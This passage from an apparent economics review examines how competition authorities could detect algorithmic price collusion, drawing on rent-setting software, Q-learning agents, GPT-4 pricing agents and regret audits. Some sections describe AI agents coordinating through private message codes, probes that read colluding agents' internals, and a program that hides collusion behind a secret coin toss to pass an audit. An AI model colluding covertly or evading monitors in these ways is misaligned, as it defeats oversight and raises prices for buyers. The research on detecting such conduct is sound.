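| 2016–2019 | 0.71 |

Human landlords charged too much in the recession and too little in the recovery. For an apartment with a one-shot Nash markup of $550, a value of 0.71 means a rent about $160 below the competitive benchmark. An investigator who used human landlords as the benchmark during the recovery would add that $160 to the $25 and attribute the total to coordination. In 2009–2011, the same method could have made coordinating landlords look unusually competitive. For example, Calder-Wang and Kim calculate that software users in Seattle charged less in 2009 than they would have without the software, even though the model attributes a small increase to coordination. By 2019, coordination and faster reactions both pushed users' rents up.

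There is some reason to doubt the exact values. A landlord who went from 0.71 to the competitive markup would raise the rent by roughly a tenth, but users' rents in those years were only 2 to 3 percent higher than non-users'. The two calculations cover different sets of buildings, which may explain part of the gap. Errors in the model of costs or demand may also be affecting the estimates.

Even so, they show how far the software's effect can differ from the effect of coordination. In the recovery, software that reacted just as quickly but maximised each landlord's profit separately would also have raised rents.

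### Empty apartments and the option to wait

The one-shot Nash benchmark treats each year as a separate game in which a landlord chooses a rent and tenants respond. Real landlords also decide whether to rent an apartment now or wait for a better tenant.

Suppose a landlord can rent an apartment today for $1,500 a month. If the landlord waits a month, there is an even chance that someone will offer $1,800, and otherwise it will still rent for $1,500. Over the coming year, renting now brings in $18,000, while waiting brings in an average of $18,150 (11 months at an average of $1,650). If the better offer were only $1,600, waiting would bring in an average of $17,050, so the landlord should rent now. Uncertainty about demand can therefore cause high rents and empty apartments.

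*Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026) builds a model around this choice. In the model, tenants arrive at random and stay for an uncertain time, and a full building drops out of the market until someone moves out. The paper calculates rents when each landlord knows only its own occupancy, when all landlords know one another's, and when they maximise joint profit.

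*Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, by Doane, Froeb and colleagues, applies the results to the case against RealPage. Froeb and Tschantz have worked as consultants on algorithmic price-fixing cases, and Doane is affiliated with two economic consultancies. They start by noting that Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is small. They put it at about 1.5 percent of rent, while cartels typically raise prices by 10 percent or more.

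Their explanation is that full buildings can't take in a competitor's tenants. A landlord that raises its rent when its competitors are full loses few tenants to them, so it can charge a high rent on its own and would gain little by coordinating. In the markup formula above, the shares dⱼ would be smaller. If competitors could take in only half as many of the tenants who left, the benefit of coordination would fall by about half.

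This mechanism is sound, but it may not be needed to explain the small estimate, because most departing renters leave the data altogether. The buildings also aren't usually full. The average building has 194 apartments and about 93 percent occupancy, so it could take in a dozen more tenants. Doane and colleagues also exaggerate the contrast they want to explain, because they compare 1.5 percent of the rent with 28 percent of the margin at German petrol stations. The $25 is between 4 and 5 percent of a $550 markup, which is still much smaller than the German figure, but by a factor of about six instead of nearly 20.

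They also argue that the software may lower rents, because landlords with better forecasts have less reason to hold apartments empty in the hope of a better offer and should fill more of them at lower rents. Calder-Wang and Kim found instead that, during the recovery, users had higher rents and lower occupancy than non-users, and that both differences grew as more of the neighbours adopted the software. Better forecasts may have had some effect, but it was not the main one.

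Doane and colleagues reason that landlords who can see their competitors' vacancies will compete harder for tenants when many units are vacant, so they object to the settlement's ban on using recent data from competitors. But a landlord that can see its competitors are full will also raise its rent. Other models of sellers with limited capacity predict that sharing such data increases profits even without collusion, so the effect on rents depends on the details of the market.

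The value of waiting is the part of the objection that most weakens the conduct test. It is an opportunity cost of renting an apartment today, and it doesn't appear in any company's accounts. If it is higher where there are many close substitutes, the exclusion restriction fails. Calder-Wang and Kim reply that waiting matters less for apartments than for hotel rooms, because one empty day is a small part of a lease that lasts a year or more. They also caution against using their test where timing is important. They don't estimate the value of waiting, so the size of this problem is unknown.

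### How much could shared information explain?

Both sides of this dispute agree that the software changes what landlords know. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), examines how much of the rise in rents this change could explain without coordination.

A small market shows the idea. Four sellers have no costs, and each sells

q = A − (its own price) + 0.2 × (the sum of the other three prices).

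Good and bad months are equally common, and A is 1.2 in good months and 0.8 in bad ones. If sellers each maximise their own profit and can't tell which kind of month it is, they always charge 0.71. If they can tell, they charge 0.86 in good months and 0.57 in bad ones, which still averages 0.71. In this market, no arrangement for sharing information about demand can change the average price of independent sellers or push any single price above 0.86. Sellers who coordinate fully charge 1.25 on average.

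An investigator who sees an average price of 1.25 but doesn't know the sellers' costs can't rule out independent pricing, because independent sellers with a marginal cost of 0.75 would charge the same price. They would charge it only at that cost, so if the investigator can show that the true cost is well below 0.75, better information cannot explain the price.

Real demand curves are not straight lines, so information can also affect average rents, and a range of costs may fit. Calder-Wang and colleagues find that range without knowing what data the software shared, using a concept called Bayes correlated equilibrium. In this concept, a hypothetical adviser who knows more about the market than the landlords do privately recommends a rent to each. The outcome is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if every landlord does best by following its recommendation, given what it can infer from it. The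 set of all such outcomes covers everything that independent landlords could do with any information about the current market. A further condition is that a landlord's best estimate of demand must be right on average and can't vary more than demand itself.

The result is a set of marginal costs at which the observed rents are compatible with independent pricing. If the true costs lie inside the set, the rents fall in a "gray zone", the draft's term for rents that information might explain. If the costs lie outside it, Calder-Wang and colleagues conclude that landlords must have relied on the threat of later punishment.

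That last step is not justified for software that learns, because the method assumes that every landlord responds correctly to what it knows. Programs like those in Baek and colleagues' study estimate demand incorrectly and can reach prices outside the set without any threats. The method also relies on Calder-Wang and Kim's demand estimates, so any error in those affects its results. But it replaces a single benchmark with a range, which better describes what an investigator knows about software whose data and code are secret.

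### A test that needs no benchmark price

In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement to Adopt a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, Harrington (2024) asks whether the prices of firms that use the software rise as more of their competitors adopt it. This approach doesn't require estimating the competitive price.

The market with four sellers shows why this might work. Suppose some sellers buy software that can tell good months from bad, while the rest know only the average. An independent seller that uses the software sets its price so that

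2p = A + 0.2 × (sum of the other three prices).

If the software maximises its users' joint profit, each user also counts the sales that its price brings to the other users. The condition becomes

2p = A + 0.2 × (sum of the other three prices) + 0.2 × (sum of the other users' prices).

The extra term is zero when only one seller has the software, and it grows with each additional seller that adopts it. Without this term, adoption makes prices more variable but doesn't change their average.

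| Sellers using the software | Independent users, good months | Independent users, bad months | Independent users, average | Coordinating users, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.25 |

An investigator can therefore look for coordination by comparing markets with different numbers of users. The investigator doesn't need to know the competitive price (0.71) or any costs, as long as costs don't vary with adoption.

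Calder-Wang and Kim's comparison of neighbourhoods is close to this test, and rents rose with the number of users. The German result is similar but more abrupt than the example would suggest, because margins didn't rise at all until every station had adopted the software. In a market with three stations, coordination between two of them should already have had some effect.

The table shows that in good months prices rise with adoption even among independent sellers, so data from a boom alone could falsely suggest coordination. This is unlikely with the apartment data, because they cover a recession as well as a recovery, and rents rose with local adoption in nearly every year. The constant average price depends on the demand curve being a straight line. If it is curved, better information can raise or lower the average price without any coordination.

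Why landlords adopt the software also matters. If they buy it mainly where costs are rising, rents will rise with the number of users because of those costs. Comparing the same building over time removes permanent differences between neighbourhoods, but not differences that develop as adoption spreads.

The derivation also assumes that the software's quality doesn't depend on how many firms use it. But a program that learns from its customers' data may improve as it gains customers. If Doane and colleagues are right that better forecasts lower rents, that improvement could hide the effect of coordination.

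Learning errors are a more serious problem. The kind in Baek and colleagues' study occurs only when several programs are learning at once, so it becomes more likely with every firm that adopts the software. Prices would then rise with the number of users even though the software tried to maximise each firm's profit separately, and Harrington's test would classify the firms as coordinating. In earlier work, Harrington argued that a developer has good reason to recommend competitive prices, since high ones would discourage new customers. Calder-Wang and Kim answer that rents that rise with the number of users might help the developer keep its existing customers. An authority cannot learn from either argument what a particular program was designed to do, and a developer might not know that its program makes this kind of error. To separate the error from coordination, an investigator would have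 to examine the program or run it.

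## Can the counterfactual be produced by rerunning or retraining the agents?

An authority can copy software agents and run them thousands of times in a simulated market. This is similar to making a cartel's managers repeat the same year without speaking to each other, which is impossible. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues suggest that agencies and courts could demand suspect pricing programs from firms and test them in close replicas of the industry.

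Agents rerun under the same conditions will usually reach high prices again. To find out what they would have done without coordinating, the investigator has to change something, such as a price, an agent's partner, the information it receives or its instructions. The meaning of the result depends on which of these is changed, and few of the changes produce a benchmark price.

### Forcing a price cut

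In the forced-deviation test, Calvano and colleagues made one trained Q-learner charge, for a single period, the price that would earn the most against its rival's usual price.

When both programs had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own price to about 1.54 in the next period, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices then recovered. The forced cut reduced the discounted profit of the program that made it by 3 to 4 percent on average. Across all sessions, cutting the price was unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time.

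Den Boer and colleagues use a small example to show how this pattern can mislead. Two sellers can charge only 1.925 or 1.473. Both charge 1.473 if only seller 1 charged it in the previous period, and 1.925 otherwise. The investigator forces seller 1 to cut its price.

| Period | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 |
| Forced cut | 1.473 | 1.925 | 0.368 |
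| Next period | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 |
| After that | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.338 |

No threat is keeping seller 2's price high. Neither program reacts if seller 2 undercuts, so it could charge 1.473 forever and earn 0.368 per period. When the cut is forced on seller 1 alone, seller 1 gains 0.030 and then loses 0.115, which looks like cheating followed by punishment and forgiveness. Forcing a cut on seller 2 as well would have revealed the missing threat.

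Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, ran a broader set of tests on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners. They reproduced the original pattern, then forced one program to raise its price to the joint-profit level. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its own price, to about 1.51 on average, much as it did after a price cut. In 914 pairs, prices ended up in the same place from all 225 possible starting combinations, so a return to high prices after a forced cut is weak evidence of forgiveness.

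Returning to high prices from every starting point isn't evidence against punishment either. In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues identify a collusive equilibrium with this property, in which both sellers charge the high price if their last prices matched and the low price if they differed.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But when they calculated the best long-run plan against each frozen rival, it raised profit by 17.5 percent on average, and only 124 of the 2,048 programs had nothing to gain. The rivals' responses therefore deterred a single cut followed by a return to the old strategy, but not a better-planned departure.

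Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions, each program played a best response to the other along the path that prices followed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the difference arises mainly because the earlier check considered only one-step changes. Longer training also matters. In five pairs trained until they met the original stopping rule, the average gain was 10.4 percent. The result may not apply to other kinds of software, since *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports punishments that discourage deviations in successful runs of a more advanced algorithm.

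### High prices when the rival does nothing

An investigator could instead remove the information that agents need to coordinate. When Calvano and colleagues gave their programs no memory of past prices, profits were only slightly higher than the coarse price grid would explain. Removing memory looks like the ideal way to produce the counterfactual, because the learners and the market stay the same but the agents have no way to punish a price cut.

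Courthoud removed less information. His programs could not see their rival's prices but remembered their own last price. He also allowed only five prices and made customers more willing to switch sellers. Over 100 simulations, prices and profits settled closer to the cartel level than to the competitive one.

When Courthoud forced one of these programs to cut its price, the rival didn't change its price because it couldn't see the cut. The program that had made the cut then lowered its price further, in effect punishing itself with a few periods of lost profit before it returned to the high price.

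The program learns this habit because it rarely experiments twice in a row late in training. A single experimental price cut raises its profit in that period, but its existing strategy then makes it charge even less in the next, and the poor profits that follow count against the original cut. It would have to experiment again immediately to discover that undercutting is profitable.

Prices were high, but an investigator who looked only for retaliation by the rival would find none. Courthoud points out that the behaviour fits Harrington's reward-and-punishment definition of collusion, but accepts that the label is debatable. The benchmark is hard to define because removing all memory led to nearly competitive prices, while removing only the rival's prices from memory did not. The settings differed in other ways too, but an investigator would still have to decide how much an uncoordinated agent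 may remember.

### Retraining one agent

Courthoud also proposes a test based on the idea that agents learn to collude by adjusting to each other at the same time. An agent that learns alone might find weaknesses in its rivals' strategies. The test has four steps:

1. Train the agents together until their behaviour settles.
2. Freeze the rivals, so that they keep following the strategies they have learned.
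3. Restart one agent's experimentation, so that it prices at random at first and then relies increasingly on what it learns.
4. When it settles again, compare its profit with what it earned before.

In Courthoud's simulations, retraining raised profits, the supposed sign of collusion, both for programs that saw their rival's prices and for those that didn't. As a control, he made the rival always charge the one-shot Nash price. Retraining then changed nothing, because no other price is a better response.

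The test doesn't need an estimate of the competitive price, but it detects strategies that an agent can exploit, whether or not they are collusive. If faulty software made a rival always charge 1.925, a retrained agent would learn to charge about 1.66 and raise its profit from 0.34 to 0.41, although nobody had coordinated. But a retrained agent would find nothing to exploit in den Boer and colleagues' collusive equilibrium, because each strategy is already the best response to the other. The test could therefore miss the most stable collusion. Courthoud's control also leaves out the hardest innocent case, in which independent learners reach high prices by mistake.

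The retrained agent's price doesn't provide a benchmark either, because 1.66 is the best response to a rival that still charges 1.925. In a competitive market, the rival would have cut its price too. According to Courthoud's summary of the paper, retrained strategies are usually, but not always, more competitive.

Courthoud considers the procedure impractical in a live market. The firm would lose money while its agent experimented, and the authority would have to stop every other agent from learning. He therefore suggests using the experiments an agent has already run. Whenever an agent tries a random price, its records show what it earned and what happened next.

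For each combination of past prices and current price, Courthoud takes the most recent record. He calculates which strategy would be best if the market kept responding in the same way, then runs that strategy against the actual rival. This requires data from only one firm.

The results were less clear than those from full retraining. The calculated strategies set more competitive prices when the agents had been colluding, and offered no improvement when the rival charged the one-shot Nash price. But the profit gains were noisy for agents that saw only their own prices, and not statistically significant for agents that saw both. Courthoud's summary calls the test "extremely successful", which is fair for the change in prices but not for the profits.

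Real markets would also require much more data. If an agent sees both sellers' prices before setting its next one, there are 125 combinations of those three prices to try when five prices are possible, and 3,375 when 15 are. The agent tries many of these combinations mainly at the start, when its rivals are still learning too, so its latest record of a combination may reflect behaviour that the rivals have since abandoned. Once the agent stops experimenting, it provides no new records of the combinations it no longer tries.

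### Pairing agents with strangers

Agents trained in separate runs have had no chance to develop a shared convention, so the prices they charge when they first meet could serve as the non-collusive benchmark.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso froze their trained programs and paired them with programs they had not trained with. A price-based index similar to the profit-gain index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, which in this market means the average price fell from about 1.78 to 1.53. Taken at face value, the non-collusive benchmark for these programs would be about 1.53, slightly above the one-shot Nash price of 1.47.

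The average of 1.53 is misleading, though, because prices were either at the bottom of the grid or scattered widely above that level. The programs faced combinations of prices that they had seldom met in training, and their responses were close to arbitrary. The average may therefore reflect limited training on these combinations more than competition.

If the programs keep learning, a benchmark made by pairing programs that had not trained together would also change over time, with a low price in the first few rounds and a much higher one later. When Calvano and colleagues paired such programs and let them continue to learn, the profit-gain index fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then rose again. It settled somewhat below its original level, in less than a tenth of the original training time. Luo and colleagues' programs, which could also keep learning, reached high prices with unfamiliar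 partners too.

### Is there a neutral prompt?

Agents based on large language models need no training in the particular market, so an investigator can rerun them much more quickly. However, they follow written instructions (prompts), and small changes in wording can affect prices.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods in the standard simulated market. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices, along with its own sales and profits, and could write plans for its next turn. It didn't know the demand curve and couldn't send messages to its rival.

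All the prompts made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore different strategies. One version, which I'll call the profit prompt, added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The other, the sales prompt, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and noted that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

In 21 runs with each prompt, both led to prices above the one-shot Nash price. Prices were substantially higher with the profit prompt, sometimes above the joint-profit price. Agents with the profit prompt also said, when asked, that a lower price would sell more, so the sales prompt didn't give its agents any essential extra knowledge. In a 2026 version of the paper, Fish and colleagues report that their findings hold with GPT-5.2.

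If a firm used the profit prompt and an authority reran its agent with the sales prompt to find the competitive price, the difference between the two prices would measure the effect of changing a few sentences in the prompt. The authority could hardly call either prompt neutral, since one discourages risk and the other suggests undercutting. Removing both additions wouldn't guarantee a neutral prompt, because an instruction to maximise long-run profit may itself discourage price cuts.

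A more defensible approach would be to test many prompts that an independent firm could plausibly have written, and report the range of prices. This could show that a firm's wording raised its prices unusually far. It still couldn't show what agents would do without coordinating, because every prompt in the range might lead to supracompetitive prices, as both of these prompts did.

Fish and colleagues also made a more precise comparison by resetting finished runs to an early period, replacing an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and recording the next price. Across 3,024 trials, the price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run, or about 4 percent of the joint-profit markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered the price by 0.038.

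They had also erased the agent's other notes, which could have affected the price. But they did so in both experiments, so the erasure alone can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions. This is good evidence that the agents' plans affected their prices, but it covers only the next price and doesn't show where the market would have settled if the agents had never worried about a price war.

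### Choosing a control group

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) tests whether two agents that exchange messages have a private understanding. The test replaces the suspected partner with an outsider, a new copy of the same model with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instructions, memory or notes. The investigator rewords a message without changing its meaning, then compares how much the partner's and the outsider's actions change. If only the partner reacts, it may be using a private code.

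Denamganaï tried this in a simulated auction with three sellers and three buyers, running ten markets under each of five conditions. Each reaction to the rewording is measured from 0 to 1, and the gap in the table is the partner's reaction minus the outsider's. The last column shows, for comparison, how many markets a language model flagged as collusive after reading all the sellers' messages.

| Condition | Gap | Markets flagged from messages |
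|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 of 10 |
| Joint reward, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward, openly stated intentions | −0.10 | 10 of 10 |
| Joint reward and private code | 0.59 | 6 of 10 |
| Private code and stated intentions | 0.48 when they agreed, 0.53 when they conflicted | 9 of 10 |

The gap was clearly above zero only where there was a code. The language model flagged more of the markets without collusion than of those with only a code, because sellers in the markets without collusion talked openly about minimum prices. Denamganaï counts these flags as false alarms, but a competition authority might not, because sellers whom nobody had instructed to collude may still have done so. When the language model read only the messages of the seller sending the code, it flagged none of the 50 markets.

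The outsider is a good control for private information because it shares nearly everything else with the partner. For the same reason, the test would understate the effect of a convention that both copies had learned in training. The test also failed to detect the pair that shared a reward but used no code.

The outsider's prices would make a poor benchmark. In the markets with a code, 89 percent of the outsider's replies to the original messages gave a price higher than the partner's previous asking price, partly because the code was sometimes used to tell the partner to cut its price. An investigator who treated the outsider's prices as the competitive level could conclude that the private arrangement had lowered prices.

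Research on probes, which are small classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, shows how a poorly chosen control group can make a detector look better than it is. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly perfect detection of agents instructed to collude, but only partial success when collusion emerged without instructions.

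Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, suspected that such probes were detecting the instruction to collude instead of the decision to do so. They simulated committees that discuss a case and vote, and added agents that received the instruction but refused it. Each score below is the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen control agent, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

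| Control group | Probe | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with no instruction to collude | Published method | Close to 1 |
| Agents that refused the instruction | Published method | 0.46 |
| Agents that refused the instruction | Trained to recognise refusers | 1.00 |
| The same refusers, with the instruction removed from the text | Trained to recognise refusers | 0.61 |
| Agents that freely chose to refuse, with the instruction removed | Trained on agents' own choices | 0.73 |

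Most of the agents that refused had an extra sentence in their prompt saying that they had decided not to take part, so a probe could succeed by detecting that sentence. Removing the instruction also gives the probe unfamiliar input, which may account for some of the drop to 0.61. The agents that chose freely are a better control, because those that joined and those that refused had the same prompt. The score of 0.73 suggests that the probe can detect the decision itself, though much less reliably than the original results implied.

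The same mistake is easy to make with pricing agents. If an authority compares agents told to avoid price wars with agents given no such instruction, a detector may learn to recognise the instruction, including in agents that ignore it. The timing of the test also matters. Mohsin and Rahman found that checking for votes in favour of the colluders' option scored 0.99 after the vote but was useless before it. A pricing detector tested only on successful cartels might likewise have learned to recognise little more than high prices.

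### What changes when the agents run again

Even an exact copy of the software may not settle at the same price twice. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price market, 41 percent of simulations ended in the collusive equilibrium described above, and about 4 percent ended with both sellers always charging the low price. Another 2 percent ended with sellers that would respond to any price cut by charging the low price forever. In the rest, the sellers' strategies were not in equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs, which chose among 15 prices, settled at 1.78 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.08. An investigator would therefore need to rerun the software many times and compare the observed price with the whole range of results.

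The details of training can affect the results more than chance does. With 100 possible prices instead of 15, Calvano and colleagues still found a profit-gain index of 70 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept the training time fixed and found a price index of 0.24, equivalent to a profit-gain index of roughly 37 percent. An authority that had a firm's algorithm but not its training schedule could get the benchmark badly wrong.

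Language models add randomness of their own. When Denamganaï replayed unaltered prompts, the agent's most common reply matched its original action in 84 percent of turns in one set of markets and 92 percent in another. Over a long run, one different price enters the history that both agents see, so small differences can accumulate.

A rerun usually needs a model of demand too. If frozen programs respond only to past prices, an investigator can trace their reactions to a forced price cut without a demand model. But retraining requires profit data, and the language-model agents also saw sales figures, so the simulation has to supply both. Suppose the investigator sets differentiation in the standard market at 0.30 when the true value is 0.25. Perfectly competitive agents would then settle at about 1.55 in the simulation instead of 1.47. If the observed price were 1.70, the estimated overcharge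 would be 0.15 per unit instead of 0.23.

The investigator also has to decide whether the other agents can respond to the changed agent. Freezing them isolates the effect of changing one agent, but real rivals would respond to its new prices. If they can respond and keep learning, they may start to coordinate again, as agents that had not trained together appear to have done in Calvano and colleagues' study. The rerun would then produce another supracompetitive price instead of the non-collusive benchmark.

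## Can an audit avoid naming a competitive price?

Rerunning agents rarely produces a competitive price that an authority could trust, and it often requires a model of demand. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that needs neither a competitive price nor a demand model. The auditor uses one seller's records to estimate whether it could have earned more by charging different prices, given the customers and rivals it actually faced. The seller passes if it was already earning about as much as it could, however high its prices were. A cartel member should fail, because keeping its price high for the group means giving up the profit from undercutting.

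Whether a seller's prices were close to the best available depends on its marginal cost, which the auditor may not know. The seller therefore passes if its prices were close to the best available for at least one cost the auditor considers plausible. Failing shows that the seller did not behave competitively, but uncompetitive behavior is not necessarily collusion, as Hartline argued about manipulated learners.

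### Two ways to measure regret

Regret is the profit a seller missed by not charging something else. The audit uses calibrated regret:

calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ)].

T is the number of periods, pₜ is the price the seller charged in period t, c is its marginal cost, and xₜ(p) is the quantity it would have sold in that period at price p. σ is a replacement rule, such as "charge 2 whenever you charged 3". To find the best rule, the auditor picks, for each price the seller used, the replacement that would have added most to profit over all the periods with that price, and then adds up the gains.

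Best-in-hindsight regret, which the no-regret algorithms described earlier keep low, is a weaker measure because it compares an agent's pricing only with charging one fixed price throughout.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows the difference with an example. Two sellers with no costs can each charge 1, 2 or 3, and the one-shot Nash price is 2 for both. Suppose both charge 1 for 100 periods and then 3 for 110 periods. The table shows what seller 2 could have earned at each price.

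| Seller 2's price | Profit per period while seller 1 charges 1 | Profit per period while seller 1 charges 3 | Total at this price throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.385 | 0.795 | 125.95 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 1.230 | 165.30 |
| 3 | 0.385 | 1.155 | 165.55 |

Seller 2 earned 165.55, exactly what the best fixed price would have earned, so its best-in-hindsight regret is zero. But if it had charged 2 every time it charged 3, it would have earned 0.075 more in each of 110 periods. Averaged over all 210 periods, its calibrated regret is 0.039.

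Seller 1 can cause this deliberately. Many standard no-regret algorithms nearly always charge whichever price would have earned the most so far. After 100 periods against a price of 1, price 1 would have earned 38.5, price 3 very slightly less, and price 2 only 30. When seller 1 switches to 3, price 3 quickly overtakes price 1. Price 2 would now earn the most per period, but it needs 113 periods to make up its deficit of 8.5, and the example ends after 110.

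Both sellers earn more than they would have at the one-shot Nash price, 264 instead of 258 for seller 1 and 166 instead of 162 for seller 2. Both have zero best-in-hindsight regret, so an auditor using that measure would pass them. Both would fail under calibrated regret, since seller 1 would have earned more by charging 2 whenever it charged 1. In this example, buyers pay only 2.4 percent more in total, because the early low prices nearly offset the later high ones.

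*The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains why algorithms with no calibrated regret resist this kind of steering. These algorithms keep a separate set of scores for the periods in which they charged each price. When one starts charging 3, it begins a new set, which soon shows that 2 would earn more.

Private information can also hide cooperation from the weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret. In another market, the sellers' costs are 0.10 and 0.20, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 charges 0.30 to buyers it knows value both products at 0.50 or less, and 0.66 to everyone else. Its sales at 0.30 earn it 0.020 per period, slightly more than the 0.019 it gives up by not undercutting seller 2. No single price would have earned it more, so its best-in-hindsight regret is not positive.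 Its calibrated regret is positive, because it would have earned more by charging less whenever it charged 0.66.

Sellers may pass the audit even if their prices move together. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher, and Hartline and colleagues don't want to penalise that.

### Which costs would excuse a high price?

In the market with costs of 0.10 and 0.20, the one-shot Nash prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Hartline and colleagues give 0.60 and 0.66 as prices the sellers could charge if they colluded.

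When seller 2 charges 0.66, seller 1 sells 0.94 − p at any price p up to 0.66. Its best price is therefore (0.94 + c)/2, where c is its cost. That is 0.52 at its true cost of 0.10, and would be 0.60 if its cost were 0.26. A similar calculation for seller 2 gives the rest of the table.

| | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True cost | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| One-shot Nash price | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Collusive price | 0.60 | 0.66 |
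| Calibrated regret at the true cost | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| Cost at which the collusive price is the best reply | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Both sellers pass if the auditor accepts that their costs might be 0.26 and 0.38. A seller can also pass by exaggerating its cost less, because the auditor has to tolerate some regret. With a tolerance of 0.001, seller 1 passes if any cost between 0.19 and 0.32 is plausible.

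The audit therefore replaces a single benchmark price with a range that depends on what the auditor knows about costs. If both sellers could plausibly claim costs 0.05 above the true ones, they could charge about 0.03 more than the one-shot Nash prices and still pass. In the standard simulated market, a perfect cartel with a true cost of 1 would pass if a cost of 1.53 were plausible. A retailer's invoices might narrow the range a good deal. A landlord's costs are harder to narrow down, since they include the value of waiting for a better tenant.

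Hartline and colleagues documented a false negative of this kind in 2025. They ran two Q-learners without memory in the same market for a million periods, with 19 possible prices, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The learners usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 when calculated with its true cost of 0.10, but about 0.003 with a cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would flag the seller, but one who thought 0.30 was plausible would not.

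Learning errors, not a false cost entered by a user, led these programs to prices that would have been competitive at a higher cost. If pricing software had to log the cost its user entered, as the researchers suggest, the auditor would see 0.10 and catch this case, but a firm that deliberately entered 0.26 would still pass. The researchers accept this because regulators already face the same problem with human price-setters, and recommend investigating which costs are reasonable for the industry. That requires much of the work the audit was meant to avoid, although a plausible range of costs is easier to defend than an exact competitive price.

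### Sales at prices the seller didn't charge

A seller's records show how much it sold at the price it charged, but not how much it would have sold at other prices. To estimate that, the auditor relies on the program choosing its prices partly at random.

Suppose a program charges 0.50 with probability 0.9 and 0.60 with probability 0.1. The auditor multiplies the sales in each period at 0.60 by ten, counts the other periods as zero, and averages over all periods. This gives an unbiased estimate of average sales at 0.60 over the whole record. It works even if demand and rivals' prices kept changing, because only chance determined when the program charged 0.60. The auditor needs a record of the program's probabilities, but no demand model or data from rivals.

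The drawback is that rarely used prices get very large weights, which makes the estimates noisy. The papers give this number of periods as sufficient:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p̄/r)² × (1/π + 1)².

Here k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest of them, π is the smallest probability the program assigns to any price, and α is the accepted chance of error. With this much data, a seller whose true regret is at most r should pass, and one whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost should fail.

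Colluding costs seller 1 only 0.006 per period, because profit changes little near the best price. Even an auditor who knew this figure would have to set r at about 0.003 to catch the collusion. With ten prices up to 1, each charged at least 1 percent of the time, and a 5 percent chance of error, the formula calls for 1.9 trillion periods of data. At one price per second, collecting that would take about 60,000 years. The formula covers the worst case, so less data may be enough in practice. Still, Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and think the audit is best suited to online markets with very frequent transactions.

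More experimentation would reduce the amount of data needed, but it would also add to the seller's regret. A seller could charge each of ten prices at least 1 percent of the time by choosing at random in a tenth of all periods. That would cost an honest seller 1 facing the one-shot Nash price about 0.007 per period, slightly more than colluding costs seller 1. The auditor would then have to accept less experimentation and collect even more data.

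The auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated regret, so a shortage of data makes a seller more likely to fail. In the Q-learning simulation, the programs experimented in only 1 percent of periods, so some prices had only about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being chosen in a given period. Allowing a 5 percent chance of error, the margin would be about 150, in a market where no seller can earn even 1 per period. Every seller would therefore have failed the full test, including a perfectly competitive one. The false negative occurs only when the regret estimate is used without its margin.

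The 2024 version of the audit requires the program to have some chance of charging each price in every period. A firm may have innocent reasons to rule out a price, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. The 2025 version, which tests "pessimistic" regret, drops this requirement. If the program had no chance of charging a price, the auditor assumes that sales at that price would have matched sales at the nearest lower price the program might have charged. If there is no such lower price, the auditor assumes that every customer would have bought. These assumptions give the highest regret compatible with the data.

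For the firm that avoids 3.00, this assumption makes almost no difference. But a seller that always charges the same price will usually fail the audit, even if that price is competitive, because the auditor assumes the seller could have charged the maximum without losing a customer.

If the program's probabilities are missing, the auditor can estimate them from how often each price appears within a short window, as long as the program changes its behaviour slowly.

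The result applies only to the run that produced the records. A program might secretly toss a coin at the start to decide whether to collude, and it could pass whenever the toss led it to compete. Hartline and colleagues prove that no auditor could reliably estimate such a program's average regret from one run. Rerunning the program many times could reveal the coin toss, but the auditor would need access to the program.

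### Bids that no cost can justify

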